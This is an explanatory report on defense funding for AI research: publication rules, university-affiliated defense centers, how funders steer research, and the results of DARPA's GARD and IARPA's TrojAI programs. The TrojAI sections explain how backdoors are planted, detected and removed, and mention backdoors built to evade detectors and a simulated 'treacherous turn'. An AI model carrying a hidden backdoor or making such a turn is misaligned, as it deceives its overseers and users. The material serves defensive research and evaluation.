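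Congress had already barred DoD from using fiscal 2026 money for university research done with institutions on one of the 13 lists, though a senior official may waive the ban for a particular award. DoD's policy extends the ban to all 13 lists and to research that uses equipment from a listed entity.

Co-authorship is less serious, and under the guide it isn't enough by itself to justify refusing an award. But officials use the lists current at the time of review, so an old paper can become a problem when the government adds a co-author's employer to one. A co-author who was only a student at a listed university doesn't count as affiliated with it, but a postdoctoral or visiting researcher does. The matrix mentions journal publications, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, but relying on that difference would be unwise.

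Alibaba is a practical example for AI researchers, many of whom use its Qwen models because anyone can download the weights. DoD has put Alibaba on the 1260H list. A court order in July 2026 temporarily lifted one contracting ban that affected the company, but the department told contracting officers to keep treating it as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. DoD therefore couldn't fund a proposal for joint research with Alibaba's staff. A principal investigator who had published with an Alibaba employee in 2024 would probably need to agree to some measures before receiving funding. It is less clear whether experiments on a downloaded Qwen model count as using Alibaba's "equipment", a word the guide doesn't define.

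Officials choose the measures case by case. After the award, DoD must also verify every year that the people named in progress reports aren't in a malign recruitment program. The rules don't exclude foreign researchers as such, and the guide describes international collaboration as important to fundamental research. Still, for someone whose safety work depends on colleagues in China, these rules could matter more than any publication clause.

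### The GARD solicitation as an example

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), for example, sought proposals for a four-year program on inputs that make AI models fail. DARPA could choose whether to award contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements outside the usual contracting rules.

The publication terms were fairly generous. DARPA expected that applicants could meet the program's goals through fundamental research, and it didn't anticipate any publication restrictions on awards for such research. It also refused classified proposals.

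DARPA qualified this in several ways. It could select a proposal that wasn't fundamental research and either change the planned work or require the applicant to accept restrictions. If it thought the results were highly likely to reveal the performance of military systems, the team would need DARPA's permission under the award to publish anything about the program. If the work changed during the award, the parts that were no longer fundamental would come under the security controls.

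Suppose a university team wants to prove limits on robustness and test its ideas on public images. Its proposal describes the work as fundamental, and DARPA offers a contract. According to the solicitation, the disclosure clause is in all contracts but "will not apply if the work is fundamental research". The clause itself requires the contracting officer to determine in writing that the work is fundamental, so the team should get that determination before starting. If the draft contract also gave DARPA the right to approve papers, the university could object by citing Carter's memorandum, which requires the restrictions in an award to be consistent with those in the solicitation.

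A professor working as a company's subcontractor would have to act earlier. Suppose the company plans to test defenses on a military aircraft's sensors, while the professor works only on theory. The professor's part could count as fundamental research even if the company's doesn't, but DARPA made the company responsible for explaining why in its proposal. The professor should therefore settle this with the company before it applies, because it may be too late by the time a subcontract arrives.

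Under separate ownership terms, teams would own the software and data they developed, but DARPA wanted at least "government purpose rights". These let the government, and contractors acting on its behalf, use the work for government purposes, including military ones. DARPA encouraged open-source release and expected it for the program's testing software. Reviewers would also consider whether an applicant's intellectual property restrictions might hinder the government's use of the technology. A GARD team could therefore expect to publish, but could not realistically keep its results from the military.

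### What to get in writing, and what to watch for

A university's research office usually negotiates and signs the award, so the researcher should give it these questions early. Before signing, they should have written answers on:

- **Budget category.** Which category and program element pay for this award? If the money is 6.2, does the award name the campus as the place of work?
- **Fundamental research.** Has the contracting officer determined that the project is fundamental research, including any subcontracted part? Better still, will the agency leave out the disclosure clause?
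- **Publication.** Can the sponsor only comment, within a fixed number of days, or can it block release? Do the same terms cover code, data, model weights, talks and students' theses?
- **The prime contract.** What does it require on publication, foreign researchers and data, and which of those terms will the prime pass down?
- **Materials.** Will the sponsor supply anything that is classified, export-controlled or CUI? May the team refuse it?
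- **People and tools.** Can students of any nationality take part? What measures does DoD want because of past collaborations, and does it object to models from listed companies?
- **Ownership.** What rights will the government and the prime contractor have in the results?
- **Changes.** If the sponsor wants to move the work beyond fundamental research, can the team decline and still publish its earlier results?

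Some features of an offer suggest that the work isn't fundamental research, whatever the program manager calls it:

- The money is 6.3 or higher, or it is 6.2 and the work takes place off campus.
- The contract contains the disclosure clause, and the contracting officer won't make a written determination.
- The sponsor or prime contractor must approve papers before release.
- Only US citizens may work on the project, or the sponsor must approve each foreign researcher.
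- The team's computers must meet NIST SP 800-171 or a DoD cybersecurity certification level because of the project's data.
- Reports or data will carry distribution statements B to F, the labels DoD uses to limit who may receive a technical document.
- The tests use performance data from a weapon or sensor in military service.

Any of these may be standard text that someone forgot to remove, and the research office can ask the agency to delete it. If the agency refuses, the university should assume it means to enforce the restriction.

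## Working through a defense research center

Several universities run laboratories where security clearances and review before publication are routine, although both would be warning signs in a campus award. A professor may work for such a laboratory, collaborate with it or receive a subcontract from it.

Some defense research centers are university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), like the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and others are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), like MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Both kinds can receive government work without competing for it.

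### How DoD sets up and pays the centers

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), explains the rules for these centers. An agency may create one only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The center may have access to sensitive government and company data that other contractors can't see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and can't use this access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts, though the organization that runs it may still compete for them. Each contract to run a center lasts up to five years, but the agency can keep renewing it. Carnegie Mellon has run one such center, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), since the 1980s.

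The Department of Defense (DoD) sponsors 10 of the 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Universities run two of those 10, the Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred DoD from creating more FFRDCs. It also caps the staff time DoD can use at the existing ones. DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* gives the current limit as 6,053 staff positions, and the centers' sponsors usually ask for far more.

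The Department of Defense (DoD) has created eight new university affiliated research centers (UARCs) since 2002. No statute defines them, so the main rules are in DoD's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010). A new UARC must receive, on average, more than $6 million a year in noncompetitive contracts to maintain a research or engineering capability that DoD considers essential. Universities normally compete to be chosen, but DoD's research chief can waive the competition for a university with a long record of such work. One armed service or DoD office then becomes the primary sponsor and reviews the center about every five years.

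University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) may compete for science and technology work unless their contracts forbid it. They generally can't bid against companies for development or production work that draws on expertise they built with funding awarded without competition.

DoD lists 15 UARCs. The amounts below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development* and include money from civilian agencies.

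| University and center | DoD sponsor | Federal obligations, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | 1,294.0 |
| Utah State, Space Dynamics Laboratory | Missile Defense Agency | 213.5 |
| Penn State, Applied Research Laboratory | Navy | 129.2 |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | Army | 110.7 |
| Southern California, Institute for Creative Technologies | Army | 95.3 |
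| Texas at Austin, Applied Research Laboratories | Navy | 83.0 |
| MIT, Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies | Army | 72.1 |
| Maryland, Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security | Under secretary for intelligence | 58.3 |
| Nebraska, National Strategic Research Institute | Strategic Command | 41.5 |
| Howard, Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy | Air Force | 29.0 |
| Stevens, Systems Engineering Research Center | Under secretary for research | 19.8 |
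| UC Santa Barbara, Institute for Collaborative Biotechnologies | Army | 15.9 |
| Hawaii, Applied Research Laboratory | Navy | 11.2 |
| Washington, Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | 5.5 |
| Alaska, Geophysical Detection of Nuclear Proliferation | Threat reduction and arms control office | 1.9 |

Some of these figures are probably much too low. Georgia Tech reported spending $922 million of DoD money that year, most of it presumably at its research institute, yet the table shows only $110.7 million from all agencies. Agencies may record some awards under the university's name instead of the center's.

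### The centers that matter most for AI

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is by far the largest UARC. In 2022 the Navy gave it a ten-year contract worth up to $10.6 billion, according to GovCon Wire. APL's *Robust and Resilient AI* describes some of the lab's AI research, including detecting and removing trojans and measuring robustness to deliberate attacks and natural changes in the input. APL runs the Institute for Assured Autonomy with the university's engineering school. Hopkins committed $30 million to the institute, whose subjects include privacy, fairness and defending AI systems against attack (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021).

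Much of this could come from an ordinary computer science department, but the laboratory also works on weapons. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes how its engineers adapted a ship-launched missile for fighter jets and how another group uses language models to run war games.

The SEI is much smaller. It spent $157.0 million of federal money in fiscal 2025, 90% of it from DoD (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*). It develops engineering practices for trustworthy AI and has a team that responds to AI security incidents (Carnegie Mellon University, *Renewed Mission*). SEI and APL staff helped test the detectors in IARPA's TrojAI program (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

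MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent $1.49 billion of federal money in fiscal 2025, 94% of it from the Department of Defense. It mainly develops and prototypes military technology, and it takes part in the MIT AI Accelerator.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute says its approved areas of expertise are mainly missile systems, communications networks and cyber operations, so AI testing there is likely to concern particular military systems. Howard University's center, founded in 2023, is the newest UARC and the first led by a historically Black university. It studies "tactical autonomy", which broadly means military machines that carry out short-term actions with limited human direction. Its military purpose is public from the start, as with DARPA's ACE program.

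### How the conditions differ from those of a campus grant

| Condition | Typical campus grant | Work at a center |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | The researcher proposes it | A DoD office defines it, within the center's approved areas |
| Clearance | Not needed | Needed for classified projects |
| Citizenship | Open to foreign researchers, subject to security reviews and export controls | Usually US citizens only on classified projects, and sometimes on others |
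| Publication | Free, if the work is fundamental research | Often only after review, and classified results stay secret |
| Students | Can use the work for a degree | Some take part, but restricted work may not count toward a degree |

Conditions at a center vary by project. Staff at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) publish dozens of papers in academic journals, according to its *Work with Us*, so much of their work must be open. By contrast, a ClearanceJobs advertisement for an AI project leader at APL listed a Top Secret clearance.

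Someone joining a UARC project should ask for the task order, which assigns a particular piece of work under the main contract. DoD's 2010 plan requires the office ordering the research to state its budget category, from 6.1 to 6.4, in the task order. The category matters because 6.2 research done off campus isn't automatically fundamental research, and many centers are some distance from their universities. The plan also requires DoD to use contracts for the noncompetitive work, so the standard disclosure clause may apply.

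### Carnegie Mellon's "semi-autonomous units"

Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars restricted research from academic departments but allows it in "semi-autonomous units", which are part of the university but not of any department. The policy names two such units, the SEI and the Mellon Institute.

Restricted research means all classified work, plus any other work whose sponsor requires a publication delay of more than six months. In an ordinary department, a sponsor can ask for up to six months to protect inventions, or 30 days to remove its own confidential information. If a student needs the work for academic credit, the sponsor can ask only for the 30-day review.

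Suppose the SEI wants a computer science professor to help test a classified image-recognition system. The professor can work as a consultant or take formal leave from the department. The results can't count toward promotion until they are cleared for publication. A graduate student could occasionally work on the project too, but only after receiving written notice that the work won't earn academic credit unless the results are later released. The university can't make such work a condition of admission or financial aid.

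Widder and colleagues write that academic departments can also do restricted research by exception. The policy contains no such exception, though it lets the university use its judgment where the rules don't clearly apply to a project.

However, the definition covers secrecy and publication delays but not who may take part. A project open only to US citizens but free to publish within six months apparently wouldn't count as restricted.

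Carnegie Mellon wrote in 1988 that it expected classified projects to remain a small fraction of each unit's research. A university council must review all restricted contracts every year and report on them to the faculty and student senates. Those reports are a good place to start for anyone at Carnegie Mellon who wants to know how much classified work the university does.

### What passes between center and campus

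The separation is looser in practice than it may sound, because part of a center's purpose is to move people and ideas across it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) says it has taken Hopkins undergraduates and graduate students as interns since 2014, on projects ranging from computer vision to ballistic missile systems. APL staff chair 14 of the 23 programs in the university's part-time engineering school for working professionals, and the laboratory provides secure laboratories and classified training for some Hopkins courses.

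Working with a defense laboratory can have civilian benefits. Paul Burke, an APL physicist who normally does defense work, used a sabbatical to model blood flow in children's aortas with surgeons at the medical school. APL also works with more than a dozen Hopkins centers, including the new Data Science and AI Institute, so a Hopkins professor could easily collaborate with the laboratory without applying for defense money.

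Researchers elsewhere can also take part. APL placed 111 subcontracts with 50 universities in fiscal 2025. The Stevens center has worked with software researchers on Carnegie Mellon's campus, and SERC's *Carnegie Mellon University* lists their joint reports, including one on cybersecurity. A professor offered such a subcontract should ask the center the same questions they would ask any other prime contractor.

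### The dispute over university ownership

Supporters argue that a separate center protects openness on campus. Faculty who want to work on problems that involve secrets can do so there without restricting who attends a department's seminars or leaving a student with a thesis that can't be made public. Carnegie Mellon's policy presents this arrangement as a compromise between academic freedom and open research.

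The centers also give the government expert testers who don't sell the product. A company has an interest in its own model passing a test, and its rivals may not want to show their models to one another. DoD describes UARCs as "trusted advisors and honest brokers". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) made a similar argument when it announced that it could train a large language model from scratch. In *Johns Hopkins APL Develops In-House, Mission-Relevant LLM Training Capabilities* (2026), a team member says that the government needs an adviser who understands the whole process and can vet the models it uses.

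This is a good argument for having such testers, but their independence is limited. Lincoln and the SEI get at least 90% of their federal money from DoD, so they are much more independent of AI companies than of the military. APL plans to adapt models for military use as well as vet them, so it could end up judging systems it helped build. The quality of the work is hard to check from outside, and sometimes even from inside DoD. Gallo cites a 2022 Government Accountability Office finding that the DoD office overseeing the FFRDCs lacked yearly information about their performance.

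Critics object that the university benefits from work that its own open-research rules would forbid. In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), a student group called the Hopkins Justice Collective noted that APL accounts for more than half of the $3.8 billion in research spending that puts Hopkins first in the country. The group also cited a new missile defense contract worth up to $3 billion, whose purpose it found hard to determine because much of it was classified or vague. Most of this money presumably pays for the laboratory's own work, so the rest of Hopkins gains less than the total suggests. But the two also share leaders, since the university's president and several of its trustees sit on APL's board.

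Similar objections arose at the University of Hawaii, where the Navy proposed a UARC in July 2004 and students and others later held a six-day sit-in at the campus administration building, according to Surf Wiki, which reproduces Wikipedia articles. The center still opened in 2008.

A university can keep secret work off campus without running a laboratory for it. The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* lets professors do classified research only at a facility of the government agency that awards the contract, never on university property. MIT and Stanford went further in the Vietnam era, when they gave up Draper Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute. The government does not need universities to run its testing centers either, since other nonprofits run eight of DoD's ten FFRDCs. A university mainly adds its faculty, students and reputation. Carnegie Mellon cites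 the SEI's access to campus researchers as a reason for the partnership, while critics see that access as a large part of the problem.

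## Judging what earlier programs produced

One argument for accepting defense money is that it pays for safety research anyone can use. Two finished programs, DARPA's GARD on deceptive inputs and IARPA's TrojAI on backdoors, help test that claim. Both released a lot to the public. It is harder to judge how well the results work, and the evidence is much better for TrojAI because IARPA published a long final report that includes the failures.

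### What DARPA wanted from GARD

When DARPA solicited proposals in 2019, attackers had the advantage because published defenses that stopped one kind of attack kept failing against the next. The agency wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests. The tests would start with single cameras or microphones and end with combinations of sensors. The team that built the testbed could not also build defenses, so no team would evaluate its own defenses.

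The solicitation kept GARD some distance from weapons work. DARPA called the program basic research, ruled out attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets, and told teams to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones. But it also wanted a testbed that other organizations could use, ready to hand over by the last phase.

DARPA set numerical targets for the defenses. Write N for a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P for its accuracy under attack with no defense, B for its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M for the same with the new defense. The two main measures were:

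share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. An existing defense brings it back to 34% and a new one to 58%. The new defense recovers 48 of the 80 lost points, or 0.6, which is twice as many as the old one. That would meet GARD's first-phase targets for images (0.3 of the loss recovered, and 1.3 times the existing defense's recovery) but not the second phase's, which required recovering more than 0.7.

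By the final phase, DARPA wanted 0.95 on the first measure and, on the second, 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. A score as high as 100 could simply mean that the old defense did almost nothing. If a new defense recovers all 80 lost points, it reaches 100 only when the old defense recovered 0.8 of a point or less.

The program's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists tools but no results against these targets. The tools are therefore easier to assess than the defenses.

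### GARD's tools and where they went

DARPA (2021) announced four public resources from teams at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research:

- *Armory* is a testbed that runs a defense against known attacks in set scenarios, which users can change.
- The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* is a Python library of attacks and defenses, and Armory uses many of its parts.
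- *APRICOT* is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that can fool object detectors in the physical world.
- Google's self-study collection contains defenses with known flaws, so that researchers can practice finding them.

The toolbox existed before GARD took it up, so DARPA can take credit only for developing it further. The self-study collection is perhaps the most revealing of the four. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, wanted researchers to learn how to evaluate their own work, because they often believed a defense would work broadly and then found that a slightly different attack defeated it, a problem that was still common two years into the program.

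According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, DARPA official Matt Turek announced in March 2024 that the agency had also given some of the tools to DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DoD had set up that office in 2022 to speed AI adoption across the department. Turek said the public gets open-source versions, while the office can adapt the tools to military needs. He gave the example of a sticker that tricks a model into mistaking a tank for a school bus.

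DefenseScoop doesn't name any military system that uses the tools. It quotes budget documents in which DoD described GARD's purpose as producing AI "suitable for use in adversarial environments". DoD requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, when the work was ending.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work in 2020. Four teams, with members from SRI International, Purdue University, Boston University and elsewhere, built detectors that had to work without a model's training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, ran the tests in rounds, each on one kind of model. Reese and colleagues describe a typical round:

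1. NIST trained many models and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. It released some of the models, with labels, for the teams to practice on. It sequestered the rest, meaning that it kept them where no team could see them.
3. A team put its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models, using machines with no network connection. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor.
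5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Each team could try again roughly every 12 hours.

Outside teams could enter too. Keeping some models hidden prevented people from inspecting them by hand, since IARPA wanted a detector that worked without an expert's help. NIST also held back a third group of models, because a team that submits often enough can use its scores to tune its detector to the hidden models. Over the whole program, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for these datasets, from networks with a few layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

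The main score eventually became ROC-AUC, or AUC for short. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives two backdoored models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly and scores 0.75.

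IARPA had started with a different measure, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams responded by capping the extreme probabilities in their answers, which improved their scores without making them better at telling the two kinds of model apart.

### Reading the weights

*Weight analysis* examines a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. A team first collects models known to be clean or backdoored. It summarizes the weights in each layer with numbers such as their average, spread and extremes. Then it trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers to separate the two groups, and applies it to the suspect model.

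One version skips the summaries and uses the weights themselves. If w is the list of a model's weights, the probability of a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·w + b))

where the classifier learns a and b from the known models. Since a model can have millions of weights, the researchers kept only the 1,000 that best separated the two groups.

A simpler check, from the University of California, San Diego, shows why this can work. An image classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to make the classifier label every kind of image "speed limit", the "speed limit" row tends to build up unusually large positive weights. The check adds up the weights in each row and tests whether one total stands out.

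Comparing weights across models is awkward because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting each layer's weights by size avoids this problem but loses their positions. For classifiers of handwritten digits trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one set of street-scene classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models started from the same pretrained weights and their neurons already matched. So it helps to know how the suspect model was trained, but a buyer may not have that information.

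### Searching for the trigger

*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model:

1. Take some clean inputs and pick an answer that an attacker might have wanted.
2. Add the same candidate trigger to all the inputs and see how close the model comes to giving that answer.
3. Adjust the trigger using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Repeat this many times.
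4. Do the same for other possible answers, then compare the triggers. A small one that works on nearly every input suggests a backdoor.

In the notation used earlier for robustness, this is a search for the smallest t such that f(x + t) = y for nearly every clean input x. The same t has to work across images, whereas the robustness definition allows a different change for each one.

Clean models can also have such a trigger. If a model has learned to associate cows with grass, adding grass to an image might be enough to make it report a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the program. To address this, the Purdue team developed Ex-Ray, a method that compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If the trigger only adds features that normally tell the classes apart, Ex-Ray classifies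 it as natural. Discovering natural trojans was also useful for safety, since an attacker may be able to exploit one that nobody planted.

In one round on object detectors, existing scanners needed about 50 hours to search a model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by focusing early on the most promising parts of the image and the most likely answers.

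Language models need a different approach because a word can't change by a tiny amount. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces each unknown word with probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, which can change gradually. The same group's tool for chatbots, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each vocabulary item as the first piece of a response and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to what follows. In the developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the methods they compared it with.

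The two approaches did best on different rounds. The table gives the best AUC reported for each.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The drop for weight analysis in the last row may have occurred because the 2023 round was more varied. The 2022 object-detection round used two model designs and one dataset, so the practice models closely resembled the hidden ones. A real buyer's situation is probably closer to the 2023 round.

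TrojAI also paid for research that helps attackers. Members of the program showed that someone can train a backdoor to evade gradient-based searches, and others planted backdoors that respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Defenders need to know that such backdoors are possible, but the work isn't purely defensive, and GARD's rule against inventing attacks would have excluded it.

### Perfect scores and a harder test

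In the April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.00 on only 12 hidden models. If half the models were clean, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so the detectors were clearly doing better than chance. But a test on 12 models can't show how well a detector would work on other kinds of backdoor.

The testers looked into one such kind. A model could enter the round only if its backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, but NIST had other models with less reliable backdoors, and the testers ran the four detectors on 12 of them. The scores varied a lot, and the worst were roughly what guessing would produce. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

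The loss was smaller in an earlier round on question answering, where the testers ran every submitted detector on models with unreliable backdoors and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. The fall in the language-model round may therefore depend on the kind of model or detector, but with 12 models it is hard to tell.

Another experiment used *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers gave language models prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the activity at each layer as a list of numbers, h. They averaged these lists separately for the prompts that set off the backdoor and for the others. The probe's score for a new prompt is v·h, where v is the difference between the two averages. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

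These figures measure how well the probes recognize prompts that set off the backdoor, not whether a model contains one. The researchers also had to know the trigger already to train the probes. The results depended on how the testers had planted the backdoor. The mean was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into more interpretable features without labeled examples, but they couldn't find a feature for the backdoor.

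One smaller study took up a question from alignment research. TrojAI's testers looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They set up simple simulated environments that rewarded such a turn, and none appeared through ordinary training, though the testers could easily train the behavior in deliberately. The environments were far too simple for the negative result to be reassuring about advanced AI, but a civilian safety group might have run the same sort of experiment.

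### Trying to remove a backdoor

From 2022 IARPA also paid for *mitigation*, which means disabling a backdoor while keeping the model useful. NIST scored this with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S is the backdoor's success rate and A is the model's ordinary accuracy, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. If a repair cuts the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1.

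Some methods did well on image classifiers. SRI's method for rejecting suspicious inputs scored 0.79, and a version that corrected the model's internal activity scored above 0.9.

Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, while NIST's example submission had 0.45. After the best entry's repairs, the backdoors still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a standard four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing.

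Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and write that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also admit that detectors easily overfitted to peculiarities of the practice models or of a particular round. Many were very sensitive to details such as how long NIST had trained a model. Methods for images often failed on language, and moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, despite perfect scores on a language-model round.

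### Who uses the results, and what comes next

TrojAI's datasets are public, and Reese and colleagues describe them as a standard in AI safety research, but admit they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. In their section on commercial and government impact, they mostly discuss future risks and name no company or agency that uses the detectors. The program tried its methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, which is mildly good news but also means the detectors have little record against real attackers.

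The authors write that other DARPA and IARPA programs will continue the work, but they don't name them. Two DARPA programs do closely related work. AIQ (AI Quantified) seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is about testing military AI systems against attack. A researcher who was comfortable with GARD because it excluded military systems should not expect SABER to exclude them.

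### Judging a similar program

On this evidence, defense money can pay for public tools and test data, but the case that it produced dependable defenses is much weaker. Someone assessing another program could start with its code, ideally by running it on a model the program never used. They could also check whether anyone has maintained the code since the funding ended. GARD's solicitation required every team to deliver source code, so researchers can look for a similar requirement before applying to other programs.

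Use of a program's tools by outsiders is better evidence of the program's value than the tools' release. An agency's praise for its own tools is weak evidence, and so are papers by the teams it paid. Papers by researchers with no connection to the program are stronger evidence, as is companies' use of the tools on their own products.

When judging a claimed defense or detector, it matters most who built the test and whether they built it before or after the method was finished. BAIT did well in one respect: NIST revised the language-model round after Purdue had developed the method, and BAIT scored 1.00 on the new version at the first attempt, without adjustment. A test that also changed the kind of backdoor would be more demanding.

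Transfer to the military is the one item on which people will disagree. DARPA counts the handover of GARD's tools as a success, and someone who wants safer military AI would agree, but someone who objects to helping the military would count it against the program.

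## Checking how far the funder steers the research

A defense agency can leave a team free to publish everything and still influence what a field studies. It decides which questions to fund, which proposals fit its needs and how to measure progress, and it affects which subjects students can get paid to work on. These choices may change the agenda of a researcher who never receives an order, or the researcher may have found a sponsor for work they wanted to do anyway. It is hard for outsiders, and sometimes for the researcher, to tell which has happened.

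### What the solicitations ask for

Widder and colleagues began with 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the federal government's public database of grants, and kept the 9,292 from DoD. They then discarded everything except PDF files, which left 7,187 documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

The three researchers used software to choose which calls to read closely. A search engine found keywords, and a second tool grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, so that the researchers could follow one program over time. They also trained a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, and chose 40 topics. Their findings come from reading selected calls, not from counting, and they meant their examples to suggest lines of inquiry. The study therefore doesn't support claims about what proportion of DoD's calls mention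 weapons.

Many of the examples come from calls for basic research, the 6.1 category. In 2024 the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual professors, asked for "blue sky" ideas but required a connection to long-term national security. It suggested that research on neural activity could help connect soldiers with AI through brain-machine interfaces. The Army Research Office told historically Black colleges that research on laser sensing could help aim field artillery. Another basic research program, for an "Internet of Battlefield Things," included a route to applied funding.

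Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think like the DoD because relevance to its priorities affects how their proposals are ranked. The fellowship also aimed to train students "for the defense workforce", so its influence could last beyond any single project.

The study's other main finding is a pattern the researchers call "one small problem". An agency praises a method's past success, points out a limitation that matters in military conditions, and offers money to remove it. A 2011 call, for example, noted that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people. A 2021 call praised reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its success at chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. Since each advance has some limitation, an agency can always find a reason for another round of funding.

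This description of the calls is fair, but it would also fit a lot of civilian grant-writing. A change in the fellowship's neuroscience topic is stronger evidence of steering. In 2016 the topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later years it was mostly about using the brain as inspiration for AI, and the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI systems.

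Researchers also influence the funder. Techniques appeared in the funding calls shortly after they became popular among academics, and one revised social science call replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. Widder and colleagues accept this and describe the two sides as enlisting each other, which makes it harder to tell who is leading.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers read funding calls and not awards or results. A mention of artillery in a call doesn't show that the winning professor did anything useful for artillery. A better test would take one call and compare the winners' later papers with their earlier ones, and with the papers of applicants who narrowly missed out. The researchers say that a study of the contracts would deepen their work.

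### How benchmarks changed language research

Agencies also steer research when they choose how to measure success. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field behind today's language models. The older ones remembered a small community funded by what one of them called "patient money", DARPA grants that required no deliverables. Nearly everyone knew each other, and researchers judged their colleagues' systems by watching demonstrations.

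The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences labeled with their grammatical structure, appeared in 1993, and research groups began competing to raise their scores on it. DARPA came to make such scores an important condition of funding. One interviewee credited this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year. Others credited two program managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a published tribute to Wayne discusses a shift in the agency's priorities in the mid-1980s. So the date is uncertain, and the change was probably gradual.

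The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether it was an improvement. Some regretted that funders had abandoned ideas that didn't immediately do well in evaluations, especially neural networks, which remained out of favor until 2011. Others thought shared tests had brought researchers together and helped the field drop methods that people liked for their elegance but didn't work very well.

The neural network example matters because today's language models are neural networks. But it relies on people's memories, and DARPA wasn't the only cause. Statistical methods were arriving from machine learning at the same time, and the field had become too big for people to judge work by personal acquaintance. The sample also leaned heavily toward North America and included only people with at least three relevant publications, so it probably misses anyone who lost funding early and left.

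The habit also spread well beyond DARPA's grants. Two decades later, many interviewees felt that a higher benchmark score was the only result reviewers accepted without further justification.

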